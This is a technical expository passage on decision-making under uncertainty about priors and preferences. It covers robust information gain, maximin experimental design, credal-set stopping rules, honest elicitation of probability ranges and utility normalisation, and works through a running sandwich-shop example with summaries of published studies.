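I(p, question) = average over answers of D(updated distribution ‖ p)

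Here D(q ‖ p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of log(q/p). It is zero if q and p are the same. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, illustrate the problem with two blood tests. Test A almost never misses the condition but gives a false alarm to half of healthy patients. Test B is wrong about 18.4% of the time for both groups. At a prior probability of 50% they are equally informative, but small changes to the prior affect test A much more. Applying the formula to three priors gives these gains in nats:

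| Prior probability of the condition | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.195 | 0.208 |
| 50% | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| 60% | 0.223 | 0.208 |

If the prior could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a cautious doctor would choose test B, because its lowest gain is 0.208 and test A's is 0.195.

Go and Isaac generalise this to a credal set containing every prior q for which D(q ‖ p) is at most ε, where p is a reference prior. They keep the response model fixed. The exact worst-case gain is hard to calculate, because the gain is a concave function of the prior and can have several local minimums. They replace it with a linear approximation that is exact at the reference prior, and calculate a robust gain for each question as follows:

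1. Draw a random sample of possible people from the reference prior.
2. For each person i, estimate dᵢ, the divergence between the distribution of that person's answers and the overall distribution of answers. A question with a large dᵢ would make this person easy to tell apart from the others.
3. Average the dᵢ while shifting weight towards the smallest ones, as far as ε allows.

The third step only requires optimising a single number λ:

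robust gain = max over λ ≥ 0 of [−λε − λ log(average of exp(−dᵢ/λ))]

This is the ordinary average when ε is zero and the smallest dᵢ in the sample when ε is large enough. For test A at a prior of 50%, d is 0.288 for a patient with the condition and 0.144 for one without it, so the robust gain falls as ε grows. For test B, d is 0.216 for both, so shifting weight between patients doesn't change the gain.

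The approximation never understates the true worst case and overstates it by at most ε. For the range 40% to 60%, it gives 0.201 for test A and 0.216 for test B. Both are slightly too high, but test B is still the better choice.

Inertia limits how large ε can usefully be. A prior that assigns probability 1 to one hypothesis stays the same after any answer, so its information gain is zero for every question. In the blood test example, once ε reaches log 2 (about 0.69), the set includes the prior that assigns probability 1 to the patient being healthy. The true worst-case gain is then zero for both tests and can't be used to choose between them.

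Go and Isaac tried their method on a simulated preference experiment, in which one unknown number describes a consumer's taste and each question corresponds to a position on the same scale. They chose a second prior at a divergence of 0.2 from the reference prior and set ε to 0.2. For every question, the robust gain was lower than the gain under either prior, as a worst-case estimate should be. The question with the highest robust gain was also different from the one the ordinary method rated best. But they didn't test whether the new question led to better decisions, and they chose the second prior so that the difference would be visible.

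Go and Isaac found that the method also corrects some errors from using too few random samples. In a simulated A/B test, which compares two versions of something on two groups of people, a radius of ε = 0.1 improved estimates that had been much too high. In the preference experiment, the same radius overcorrected and, for one type of estimate, changed which question looked best. They think that in most cases a definite value for ε is unlikely to be available in advance.

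### When the answer model may be wrong too

The confusing question was a problem with the response model, which Go and Isaac treat as certain. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, allow errors in both the prior and the response model. They describe question choice as a game in which the experimenter picks a question and nature picks the joint distribution of preferences and answers that makes that question least informative. Nature's choice must stay within a set average divergence of the experimenter's model. Without that limit, nature could make every answer unrelated to the person's preferences.

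The solution replaces ordinary information gain with Sibson's α-mutual information, where α is between 0 and 1. A smaller α means less trust in the model. When α is close to 1, the new measure is approximately the ordinary gain minus (1 − α)/2 times the variance of the information gained. It therefore penalises questions that are very informative in some cases and uninformative in others.

The solution also changes how the experimenter should learn from an answer:

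updated probability of u ∝ prior probability of u × L(u)^α

If people answer wrongly 10% of the time, one answer normally multiplies the odds by 9. With α = 0.5, it multiplies them by only 3, so two answers count as much as one normally would. This protects against trusting the answers too much, but people whose answers fit the model well have to answer more questions.

Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated experiments of two kinds. One was a linear regression in which the data had more extreme values than the model assumed, and the other was an A/B test in which the results varied more than the model assumed. The table shows the root-mean-square error in the estimated parameters for randomly chosen designs and for the best design at each α.

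| α | Regression, random design | Regression, best design | A/B test, random design | A/B test, best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary method) | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 0.487 | 0.591 | 0.256 | 0.098 | 0.089 |
| 0.115 | 0.478 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.075 |

For the A/B test, the best robust design cut the error by a third. For the regression, choosing a good design reduced the error far more than robustness did, and robustness improved the best design by only 4%. In both problems, the ordinary method was overconfident, and lowering α made its stated uncertainty more accurate.

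The A/B test also shows how much caution can change a design. With 100 participants, the ordinary method assigned 41 to the first version. When α was about 0.15 or less, the robust method assigned all 100 to the second. Its error was lower than the ordinary method's 0.106 for most of these values, but rose to 0.120 at the smallest, α = 0.011. A company that wanted evidence about both versions might not accept this design.

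The program can usually only estimate the robust gain by random sampling, so it may choose a question because its estimate happens to be too high. Abdulsamad and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing designs at random, with higher probabilities for those with higher estimated gains. In a larger regression problem with 16 samples, this lowered the average shortfall from the best achievable gain from 0.327 to 0.077. With 256 samples, the shortfall was 0.018, compared with 0.282 for picking the design with the highest estimate.

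Choosing α means judging how far to trust the model, so people who can't agree on a prior may not agree on α either. Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be too conservative. Both studies also measure information about the unknown parameters, regardless of which options are available. A program could therefore learn a lot about a person without learning which sandwich to recommend, as with the strategy of halving the largest gap.

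### When to stop

A program that uses a single prior can stop when the next question isn't worth the effort. If it uses a set of priors, a natural alternative is to stop when the same option is best under all of them. Cattaneo explains that if maximality or E-admissibility leaves only one option, that option is the best choice for a Bayesian with any prior in the set, so nobody who accepts the set can object to it.

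Stopping at agreement is the same as waiting for Γ-minimax regret to reach zero, because an option's largest shortfall is zero only if it is best under every prior. The program could instead stop once Γ-minimax regret falls below a threshold τ, as in ordinary minimax regret. But Γ-minimax regret can rise as people answer questions, unlike max regret over a feasible set. In the managers' example, it rose from 1.00 to 1.28 after the first "duck" answer, even though their average weights had moved closer together. A program with a threshold of 1.1 would have stopped before the question but not after it. Ham had been a good compromise between duck and cheese, but after the answer it was 1.86 points worse than duck under P₁.

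A low shortfall and a low max regret also protect people against different things. After the second "duck" answer, both managers recommend duck and the shortfall is zero. But P₂ still gives a 9% probability that the customer is a bargain hunter who answered wrongly twice and would lose 6.2 points by getting duck instead of cheese. If answers can be wrong, the max regret over all three groups stays at 6.2. A strict minimax-regret program would report a max regret of zero, but only because it treats every answer as correct.

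A program that stops asking questions once every prior leads to the same recommendation can also stop too early. In the previous section, duck was the best recommendation under every prior in the density-ratio class around P₁ before the customer had said anything, so the program would ask no questions. Yet a free question would be worth asking under every one of those priors. If customers answer correctly, "cheese or duck?" is worth between 0.38 and 1.18 points, depending on the prior, because it would identify every customer who shouldn't get duck.

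A better rule would also require, before stopping, that the next question be worth less than the effort of answering it. The priors may disagree about that as well. If the effort is equivalent to 0.5 points, some priors in the class may favour asking while others don't. A program that asks only when every prior favours it will stop sooner, and accept more risk, than one that asks when any prior does.

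Agreement may also never come, because of inertia, dilation or a question that nobody can interpret. When it does, the time it takes depends on the width of the set. In Cattaneo's example, the seven trials were enough when s was 1/3. If successes continued at the same rate, agreement would take more than 14 trials when s was 1 and more than 28 when s was 2.

A program that waits for agreement therefore needs a limit on the number of questions and a rule for choosing between the remaining options when it reaches that limit. Its choice can then depend on the set of priors as much as if it had not waited. After seven trials in Cattaneo's example, a program using Γ-maximin would still bet on success with s = 1 and on failure with s = 2.

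## Deciding what goes into the set, and on what scale

People who can't agree on a prior may also disagree about how wide the set should be. If a set of utility functions is too wide, every option can have a high max regret, so the program has to ask more questions. A set that is too narrow may leave out the person's true utility function, which makes the reported limit on their loss false.

Suppose an adviser is sure that customers care about flavour but not sure how much. The program considers every w₁ from some lower limit up to 1, and has to recommend a sandwich without asking any questions. The last column shows the loss to a customer whose true w₁ is 0.3 and who would be happiest with cheese.

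| Lower limit for w₁ | Recommendation | Reported max regret | Actual loss if w₁ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Duck | 0 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | Duck | 1 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | Fish | 2 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | Ham | 3 | 0.8 |
| 0 | Ham | 3 | 0.8 |

The three highest limits exclude this customer from the set, and this customer loses more than the reported maximum. The recommendation also changes twice, so anyone who wants the shop to sell duck has a reason to argue about the lower limit, just as they would have argued about the prior.

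### Why a set may still be easier to agree on

Two advisers can avoid arguing over whose opinion counts for more by including every weight that either thinks possible, but this weakens the guarantee. The flavour adviser, who considers weights from 0.5 to 1, could get a max regret of 2 alone, and the price adviser, who considers weights from 0 to 0.5, could get zero. With the combined set, the lowest max regret they can get is 3. One adviser with extreme views can also widen the set for everyone.

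An adviser who gives bounds only has to say what is possible, not how likely it is. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports that specifying a prior is often difficult even for statistical experts, and that usable tools for it are still fairly far off. This is not evidence that people are good at giving bounds.

If people still disagree about the width, the program can report results for several widths. Suppose everyone's best guess for w₁ is 0.6, but they disagree about the margin of error. The program recommends ham for margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with max regrets of 0, 1 and 2, and also for the full range, with a max regret of 3. Everyone can accept ham, and each person can use the guarantee for the width they believe in. In the table above, the recommendation does depend on the width, so the shop learns that it matters whether customers could have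 weights below 0.5, and it can ask the customer about that.

Starting with a set of utility functions that is too wide is usually safer than starting with one that is too narrow, because answers can shrink the set but a strict program never adds anything back. Under the formula for halving the largest gap, doubling every gap adds at most one question per parameter. With a credal set, starting too wide is riskier because of inertia.

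### Asking for a range of probabilities

*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) explains that people who consult experts usually want a single distribution. To build a credal set, we could instead ask a manager for a range, such as the lowest and highest probability that the next customer will choose duck over ham. But the manager has no particular incentive to answer carefully.

In *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2026) infer the range from bets. In the standard method for eliciting a single probability, the manager chooses between a bet that pays a prize if the customer chooses duck and one that pays the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn is red. The manager's matching probability is the proportion of red balls that makes the two bets equally attractive.

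This doesn't work for someone with a range, because the matching probability also depends on how much they dislike ambiguity. In a common model, they value a bet by giving weight α to their lowest probability of winning and 1 − α to their highest. Suppose the manager's matching probabilities are 0.66 for duck and 0.26 for ham. Both numbers fit a range for duck of 0.5 to 0.9 with α = 0.6, but the range could also be 0.65 to 0.75 with α = 0.9.

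Abdellaoui and colleagues solve this by using urns that are ambiguous too. The manager knows only that at least a proportion r of the balls are red and at least a proportion b are blue. The program looks for an urn that meets two conditions:

- Betting on duck is as attractive as betting on red.
- Betting on ham is as attractive as betting on blue.

The manager's range is then r to 1 − b. For example, at least 50% red and at least 10% blue gives a range of 0.5 to 0.9. The manager's attitude to ambiguity affects both sides of each comparison, so α cancels out unless it is exactly a half.

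The method was tested on 233 students. In one experiment, students were told the results of earlier draws from each of the bags, which held 100 green and yellow chips, and gave a range for the probability that the next chip would be green. The table shows the median width of these ranges.

| Earlier draws | Half green, from bets | Half green, stated | Quarter green, from bets | Quarter green, stated |
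|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The ranges inferred from bets narrowed as the evidence grew, but the stated ranges narrowed much less. Asking people directly may therefore produce a set that is too wide when they know a lot.

The ranges from bets could also be wrong. About 80% of them contained the probability that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would calculate from the same draws. The others missed it by less than 0.06 on average.

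The method takes up to 24 choices for each range, followed by a confirmation stage. It also works only for events that someone can check, so the manager can bet on which sandwich a customer will choose but not directly on the customer's w₁.

### Rewarding experts for honest sets

Another way to build a credal set is to collect a prior from each of several experts. Adding an expert can widen this set but never narrow it. Experts who trained together may share a mistake, which would make the set too narrow, and no disagreement among them would reveal it.

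If a single expert holds a set of priors, we might want to reward them for reporting it honestly. For a single probability, a strictly proper scoring rule does this. It scores the forecast against the outcome so that the forecaster expects the best score only by reporting their true probability. One example is the Brier score, which penalises the squared error.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that no scoring rule for sets can make an honest report at least as good as any other under every prior in the set, and strictly better under at least one. For example, someone who is sure that the chance of rain is 60% must expect a strictly higher score from reporting "60%" than from reporting "50% to 70%". But someone who honestly believes "50% to 70%" must expect to score at least as well by reporting that range as by reporting "60%", even if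 the right probability is 60%. No rule can satisfy both conditions.

One solution is for the decision maker who will use the forecast to pay the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of the utility from the resulting decision, and to announce in advance how they will combine the reported priors. The forecaster then never does worse by being honest than by lying, but a false report may do equally well. If the decision maker plans to average the priors, for example, the forecaster can report only the average for the same payment.

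To prevent this, the decision maker chooses the weights for combining the priors at random after receiving the report. The forecaster knows only the probabilities of the possible weights, and every set of weights must have some chance of being chosen. Singh and colleagues prove that an honest report is then strictly better than any other, except reports of sets that have the same mixtures.

The result assumes the forecaster judges their own prospects by the announced procedure. It also requires the decision maker to have a unique best action for every possible probability distribution, which the sandwich shop doesn't have. Ham and duck tie when the average w₁ is 0.7, and duck is best for every average above that. A payment based on the choice of sandwich therefore couldn't distinguish an expert who believes the average is 0.75 from one who believes 0.85.

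Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, keep ordinary scoring rules and ask which single forecasts a person with a set of priors would consider acceptable. Suppose someone takes both sandwich-shop managers seriously. The probability that the next customer is a flavour lover is then either 0.8 or 0.1. What we learn from their acceptable forecasts depends on their decision rule:

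- With E-admissibility, the acceptable forecasts are exactly 0.1 and 0.8, so we recover the original set.
- With maximality, they are all the values from 0.1 to 0.8, so we can't tell whether the person considers the values in between possible.
- With Γ-maximin, there is only one acceptable forecast. It is 0.5 under the Brier score and about 0.58 under another strictly proper rule, so it reveals more about the scoring rule than about the person.

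This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the rule scores single forecasts, not reported sets. But the person has to tell us every forecast they find acceptable. If they submit only one, we learn very little about the rest of the set.

### How much imprecision a user wants

The right width also depends on how cautious the user wants the program to be. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten, 2026) describes a way to measure this for programs that can give several possible labels, such as "shirt or coat" for a photograph.

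They assume that a wrong answer is worth nothing and that a correct answer with i labels is worth

(θ(i − 1) + 1)/i²

where θ is between 1 and 3. A correct single label is always worth 1. A correct pair is worth half as much if θ is 1, and just as much if θ is 3, so a higher θ means that the user minds imprecision less.

To find θ, the program shows the user a few examples with the true labels and two models' answers, one model being more cautious than the other. It chooses the examples so that the models would tie if θ were in the middle of its remaining range. For instance, when θ is 2, a correct pair is worth 0.75. A model that gives the correct single label 80% of the time then ties with a more cautious one that does so 65% of the time and gives a correct pair another 20% of the time. If the user prefers the cautious model, θ must be above 2. Each choice the user makes roughly halves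 the range.

On six datasets, each of the first five questions needed 4 to 12 examples. The user was simulated, however, and Lopes de Souza and colleagues say the obvious next step is to test the procedure on real people.

The procedure is for labels rather than sets of priors over someone's values, but a similar one could show a shop manager what a wide set and a narrow set would have recommended to past customers. That would reveal how much caution the manager wants, but not whether either set contains the next customer's utility function.

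### Why regret needs a common unit

People who agree on which preferences are possible may still disagree about how to measure them. Suppose the adviser multiplies every cheapness score by 3, so the scale runs from 0 to 30 instead of 0 to 10. If w₁ can still be anything from 0 to 1, the set still contains the same possible rankings of the sandwiches. But someone who cares only about cheapness now loses 6 points by getting ham instead of cheese, up from 2. Ham's max regret rises from 3 to 6, while cheese's stays at 5, so the program now recommends cheese instead of ham.

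A Bayesian program has the same problem, because it averages utilities across the candidate functions. Cheese and ham originally tied under the even prior, but after the change cheese has an expected utility of 16 and ham has 14. Only an option with a max regret of zero is unaffected by the scale.

For one person, standard gambles can put every candidate function on the same scale from 0 to 1. A regret of 0.2 is then always as bad as a 20-percentage-point drop in the chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst. However, this assumes the gap between those two outcomes matters equally under every candidate function, and using a different pair of outcomes could change the recommendation.

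We can also measure regret in euros. Suppose each point of cheapness is worth one euro and nobody has a w₁ above 0.9. On the original scale, ham has the lowest max regret, 2 points. We convert a customer's loss to euros by dividing it by 1 − w₁, the value of a euro to that customer. The most anyone could lose is then 20 euros with ham and 9 with duck, so the program recommends duck. The customers who care least about money have the most influence on this scale, because they would pay the most for a better sandwich. Measuring regret in euros suits a procurement client who wants to limit financial loss better than someone who wants to enjoy lunch.

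### One person's uncertain values or several people's different values

A set containing w₁ = 0 and w₁ = 1 could describe one customer whose tastes we don't know, or two friends who have to share a sandwich. The calculation is the same in both cases. But only one of the customer's possible utility functions is true, and a question can show which, whereas both friends' functions are true, so no question can remove the conflict between them.

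The friends also have no shared unit of utility. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord explain that each person's unit is arbitrary, even if their preferences over gambles determine their utility function. We can't tell from the functions alone whether Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's preference for beer over vodka.

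Normalisation solves this by giving each person's utility function some feature in common:

- **Range normalisation** gives each person's best option a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0.
- **Variance normalisation** gives each person's utilities the same variance across the options.
- **Max-mean normalisation**, which *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* also defines, gives the best option a utility of 1 and makes the average utility 0.

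The table shows the largest loss to either friend on each scale.

| Scale | Cheese | Duck | Fish | Ham | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 5 | 9 | 5 | 3 | Ham |
| Cheapness multiplied by 3 | 5 | 27 | 15 | 6 | Cheese |
| Range | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.60 | Fish |
| Variance | 2.77 | 2.65 | 1.47 | 1.66 | Fish |
| Max-mean | 2.00 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.20 | Ham |

Normalisation removes the effect of the cheapness scale, but different methods give different results. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that variance normalisation is the most plausible way to give everyone an "equal say". One objection is that someone who barely cares about lunch then counts as much as someone who cares a great deal.

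Normalised utilities also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the shop adds an egg sandwich that scores 0 for both flavour and cheapness. Ordinary max regrets don't change, because egg is never the best option. But under range normalisation, the flavour lover's scale runs from 0 to 10 instead of 5 to 10, which halves their normalised losses. Ham's max regret falls from 0.60 to 0.30 while fish's stays at 0.56, so the choice switches to ham. This is a stronger form of the menu dependence we saw earlier.

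The flavour lover could then get fish by lying. If they claim to dislike ham and cheese as much as egg, both sandwiches have a normalised regret of 1, and fish is again the choice. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by one of Cotton-Barratt's collaborators, says that any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one person decide depends on irrelevant options and can reward lying. The post admits that, in a certain sense, the collaborators' search for a principled method failed.

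Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right can use the same methods. Each theory takes the place of a person, and its measure of how choiceworthy an action is takes the place of utility. Here normalisation may contradict what a theory implies about the stakes. Under total utilitarianism, for example, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, so more is at stake when there are more people. But *Best utility normalisation method to date?* notes that one method, which normalises separately for each possible situation, gives total utilitarianism less weight in large universes and more in small ones.

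### Eliciting votes

Voting rules avoid the problem of scale by fixing in advance how much each position in a ranking is worth. With m candidates, the Borda count gives a voter's favourite m − 1 points, the next m − 2, and so on down to 0. The candidate with the most points wins.

Lu and Boutilier (2020), in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, use minimax regret to find a winner without asking voters for full rankings. Here, the uncertainty is about how each voter would complete their ranking, and regret is the number of points by which the chosen candidate could fall short of the true winner. Their version of the current-solution strategy repeats these steps until the regret is low enough:

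1. Find the candidate with the smallest max regret, and the rival that causes this regret.
2. For each voter, find the comparison that could reduce the regret most. If the program doesn't know which of the two candidates the voter prefers, it asks. If it does, it asks about another candidate that might rank between them.
3. Ask the voter whose answer could reduce the regret most.

The candidates in between affect the difference in points. For example, if a voter has said only that they prefer cheese to ham, cheese could be ahead by 1 point, or by 3 if the voter ranks duck and fish between them.

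Lu and Boutilier tested this by simulating voters' answers from real rankings. One dataset contained 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The other contained 3,662 complete ballots ranking the 12 candidates in Dublin North in the 2002 Irish election. The table shows the average number of comparisons per voter.

| | Sushi | Irish election |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for full rankings | 25 | 33 |
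| Random questions, to reach zero regret | 20.6 | 31.2 |
| Current solution, to reach zero regret | 11.8 | 18.6 |
| Current solution, as a share of full rankings | 47% | 56% |

An approximate answer required far fewer comparisons. In the Irish election, 5.8 comparisons per voter cut the regret to 18% of its initial value, while random questions took 24 per voter to do the same.

These savings depend on voters having similar preferences. In simulations where voters' rankings were almost random, the program needed nearly all of each ranking. The method also works for choosing several winners, where each voter's satisfaction depends on their favourite among them. Choosing three kinds of sushi took about 20 comparisons per voter, and choosing four Irish candidates took about 15, although the regret was close to zero after about half as many.

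Zero regret here means only that the program has found a Borda winner, and some voters may still be unhappy with the result. The Borda count also awards the same points whether a voter is nearly indifferent between two candidates or strongly prefers one. Lu and Boutilier assume that voters answer truthfully, and leave open whether voters could exploit what the questions reveal about each other's preferences.

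## The measured cost compared with using one prior

A program that keeps several priors can keep asking questions until every prior leads to the same recommendation, which takes up the person's time. Or it can stop early and recommend a compromise, which leaves them with less utility if another option would have suited them better.

We can calculate both costs for the two sandwich-shop managers. The first thinks 80% of customers are flavour lovers (P₁), and the second thinks 80% are bargain hunters (P₂). Both put 10% of customers in each of the other two groups.

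### Counting the extra answers

Suppose customers answer wrongly 20% of the time, independently on each question, and the program keeps asking "ham or duck?" Only flavour lovers prefer duck, so each "duck" reply multiplies the odds that the customer is a flavour lover by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "ham" reply divides them by 4. The number of net answers is the number of "duck" replies minus "ham" replies.

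If a prior starts with odds O, the odds after n net answers are O × 4ⁿ. Reaching some target odds T therefore takes log(T/O)/log 4 net answers. Now take two priors whose starting odds differ by a factor of R. When we subtract one number of answers from the other, T cancels out, and the priors are

log R / log 4

answers apart. The gap is the same however sure the program wants to be.

The first manager's odds for a flavour lover are 4 to 1 and the second's are 1 to 9, so R is 36 and the gap is about 2.6 answers. The table checks this against what each manager would recommend.

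| Net "duck" replies | Average w₁, P₁ | Recommendation, P₁ | Average w₁, P₂ | Recommendation, P₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | Duck | 0.31 | Cheese |
| 1 | 0.87 | Duck | 0.45 | Cheese |
| 2 | 0.89 | Duck | 0.66 | Ham |
| 3 | 0.90 | Duck | 0.82 | Duck |

The first manager recommends duck immediately, and the second only after three "duck" replies. If fractions of a reply were possible, the gap would be 2.9. This is slightly more than the 2.6 the formula predicts because the managers also disagree about customers who aren't flavour lovers. The second manager thinks such a customer is probably a bargain hunter, who would get only 2 points from duck.

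Mistaken replies cancel out correct ones, so the program has to ask more questions than the net answers it needs. The result that Escamocher and colleagues use to compare mistake counts also applies here. With an error rate of ρ, K questions yield K(1 − 2ρ) net answers on average. The table applies this to R = 36, replacing the 4 in the formula with (1 − ρ)/ρ.

| Error rate | Each net answer multiplies the odds by | Extra net answers | Extra questions, on average |
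|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 4 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.2 | 10.6 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 8.8 | 44 |

Unreliable answers therefore add many more questions than a wide set of priors does. If the set contained every prior that gives each kind of customer a probability of at least 1%, the odds of a flavour lover would range from 1:99 to 49:1. R would then be about 4,850, more than a hundred times larger than before, but at a 20% error rate the gap would only grow from 4.3 questions to about 10. The gap becomes infinite if some prior rules out flavour lovers, which is the inertia problem described earlier.

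The formula gives the distance between the most and least favourable priors in the set. For a flavour lover, a program that uses both priors asks no more questions than one that uses only P₂, because both need the same number of "duck" replies. The formula assumes that everyone accepts the same error rate. If the priors disagree about what an answer means, more answers may increase the distance between them.

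### Waiting for agreement or settling for ham

Under Γ-minimax regret, the program recommends ham if it has to decide before asking anything. It can instead repeat "ham or duck?" until the managers agree. They agree on duck once "duck" replies outnumber "ham" replies by three. They agree on cheese once "ham" replies lead by two, because cheese is then best under P₂ and tied with ham for best under P₁. The table shows the average loss for each kind of customer.

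| Customer | Duck at once (P₁) | Cheese at once (P₂) | Ham at once (both priors) | Ask until they agree | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flavour lover | 0 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| Balanced buyer | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.41 | 3.2 |
| Bargain hunter | 6.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.09 | 3.2 |

Even when the program waits, mistakes lead it to give cheese to about 6% of flavour lovers. It also gives cheese to most balanced buyers, who would have preferred ham, because their answers to "ham or duck?" don't distinguish them from bargain hunters.

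If the first manager is right about who comes into the shop, customers lose an average of 1.72 points when the system stops immediately with ham, the compromise. They lose 0.72 with duck, the choice under the right prior, which is 1 point less. Waiting cuts the average loss to 0.23 but takes 4.2 questions. If the second manager is right, the average losses are 1.16 with ham, 0.40 with cheese and 0.14 with waiting, which takes 3.3 questions.

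Both managers would rather ask questions first than serve everyone ham if answering a question costs a customer less than about 0.31 points. But the first manager would rather serve duck immediately than ask if a question costs more than 0.12 points, and the second would rather serve cheese immediately if it costs more than 0.08. When a question costs between 0.12 and 0.31 points, each manager would therefore prefer to act on their own prior, but they agree that asking is better than serving ham.

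### Asking with a prior and certifying with a set

In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003), Wang and Boutilier tested a hybrid program that uses a prior to choose its questions and a set of utility functions to judge its recommendations.

Their program asks standard gambles about the possible outcomes of a decision. It can ask about any outcome and choose any probability l of winning the best prize. A higher l makes a "yes" more informative and a "no" less informative. Wang and Boutilier prove that the minimax regret after each answer changes with l in straight segments, so the program can find the best l for each outcome exactly. They compared three ways of defining "best":

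- **Maximin improvement** picks the question whose less helpful answer reduces regret the most.
- **Maximum average improvement** gives the two answers equal weight.
- **Maximum expected improvement** weights each answer by its probability under a prior.

The first method often gets stuck, because for many questions one of the two answers leaves the regret unchanged. If that is true of every available question, they all score zero and the program stops.

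The second method can also get stuck repeating a useless question. Suppose the utility of some outcome lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A "yes" when asked whether it is above 0.8 would reduce regret a lot, but that answer is impossible. The method still gives "yes" a weight of one half, so it may ask the question. The reply is "no", which adds no information, and the method then asks the same question again.

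The third method avoids this. Under an even prior, a "yes" at 0.8 has a probability of zero, and a "yes" at 0.75 has a probability of only 8%. Wang and Boutilier prove that whenever the regret is above zero, at least one of the two answers to the method's chosen question will reduce the regret.

The methods were tested on an agent that bids for three goods in separate auctions. The agent can bid low, medium or high for each good, which gives 27 possible decisions, and it can end up with any of eight combinations of goods. Each of the 40 simulated users had random utilities between 0 and 1 for these combinations.

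| Method | Average regret bound | Average true loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement, 5 questions | Not stated | Under 0.10 |
| Expected improvement, 20 questions | Under 0.10 | Near zero |
| Expected improvement, 40 questions | About 0.04 | Near zero |
| Average improvement, 40 questions | 0.18 | Not stated |
| Maximin improvement, when stuck (at most 5 questions) | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Even choosing questions at random worked better than choosing them by average improvement on this problem, though not on a larger one with four goods and 81 decisions. So a program that was strictly cautious about its questions ended up with the worst guarantee. Caution makes sense for a recommendation, because the person may have to live with it, but a disappointing answer only wastes one question.

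A bad prior can't make the hybrid's guarantee false, because the program calculates regret over the whole feasible set. Wang and Boutilier conclude that a bad prior can only increase the number of questions, which is right if the program continues until regret falls below a threshold. But if the person will only answer five questions, a bad prior may leave them with a worse recommendation.

In the four-sandwich example from the first section, a Bayesian program with the price prior gave cheese to a customer with w₁ = 0.9 who never makes mistakes. It did so without asking anything, and the customer lost 3.6 points. The hybrid uses the price prior only to predict answers. It predicts that this customer will choose cheese over ham, which would reduce the minimax regret to zero, so it asks "cheese or ham?"

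The customer says "ham". The minimax regret is now 2, so the program can't stop. This answer had zero probability under the price prior, so the program has to choose the next question some other way. Using the current-solution strategy, it can ask "ham or duck?", and the answer "duck" brings the minimax regret to zero. With the flavour prior, the hybrid would have asked "ham or duck?" first and finished after one question. With the wrong prior, this customer therefore answers one extra question instead of losing 3.6 points.

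Wang and Boutilier assumed that answers are correct and left mistaken answers for later work. When answers may be wrong, a similar hybrid could use one prior to choose questions and stop only when every prior in a credal set supports the same recommendation.

### How far the bound exceeds the loss

Critics call minimax regret too pessimistic. They could mean that its bound overstates how much people lose, or that it recommends worse options than a Bayesian program would.

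The first complaint is correct on average. In the auction experiment, the average loss was near zero after 20 questions, when the bound was just under 0.10. The sandwich example is similar. When the customer chooses ham over duck, the program switches to cheese, with a bound of 0.80. If w₁ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average loss is only 0.11.

However, there is always someone whose loss equals the bound. A customer with w₁ = 0.7 loses 0.80 points by getting cheese. Whether planning for this customer is too pessimistic depends on who bears the loss. A shop with thousands of customers can reasonably care about the average, but someone making a medical decision makes it only once.

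The second complaint doesn't follow from the first. After the answer "ham", a Bayesian with the even prior would also recommend cheese, so using minimax regret loses nothing here. In the earlier random planning problems, minimising the largest regret raised the average cost by only about 1% compared with minimising the expected cost. The managers' disagreement is a less favourable case, since customers lose 1 point each with ham if the first manager is right.

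Pessimism also makes a program ask questions it may not need. After the answer "ham", asking "cheese or ham?" is worth 0.11 points to the Bayesian, so it stops if answering takes effort equivalent to 0.25 points. A minimax-regret program with a threshold of 0.5 has to continue, because its regret bound is 0.80.

In the auction experiment, a program that had to guarantee a loss of at most 0.04 would have asked about 40 questions, although its recommendations were nearly optimal on average after 20. The 80 questions that Boutilier and colleagues needed in the car-rental problem may likewise be more than it takes to reach nearly optimal recommendations.

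Someone who only wants a good recommendation shouldn't have to answer all of these questions. The program could stop earlier, report the bound it has reached, and let the person decide whether a better guarantee is worth more of their time.

### Starting from the wrong prior

The case for using a set of priors depends on how much harm a wrong prior does. Wang and Boutilier tested a wrong prior in a flight-booking problem, where a program chose among 20 flights from Toronto to San Francisco. Users cared about the price, delays, missed connections, the journey to the hotel and the risk of losing their room. The researchers drew each user's utilities from a strongly peaked normal distribution, with a standard deviation of about 0.17 for each outcome.

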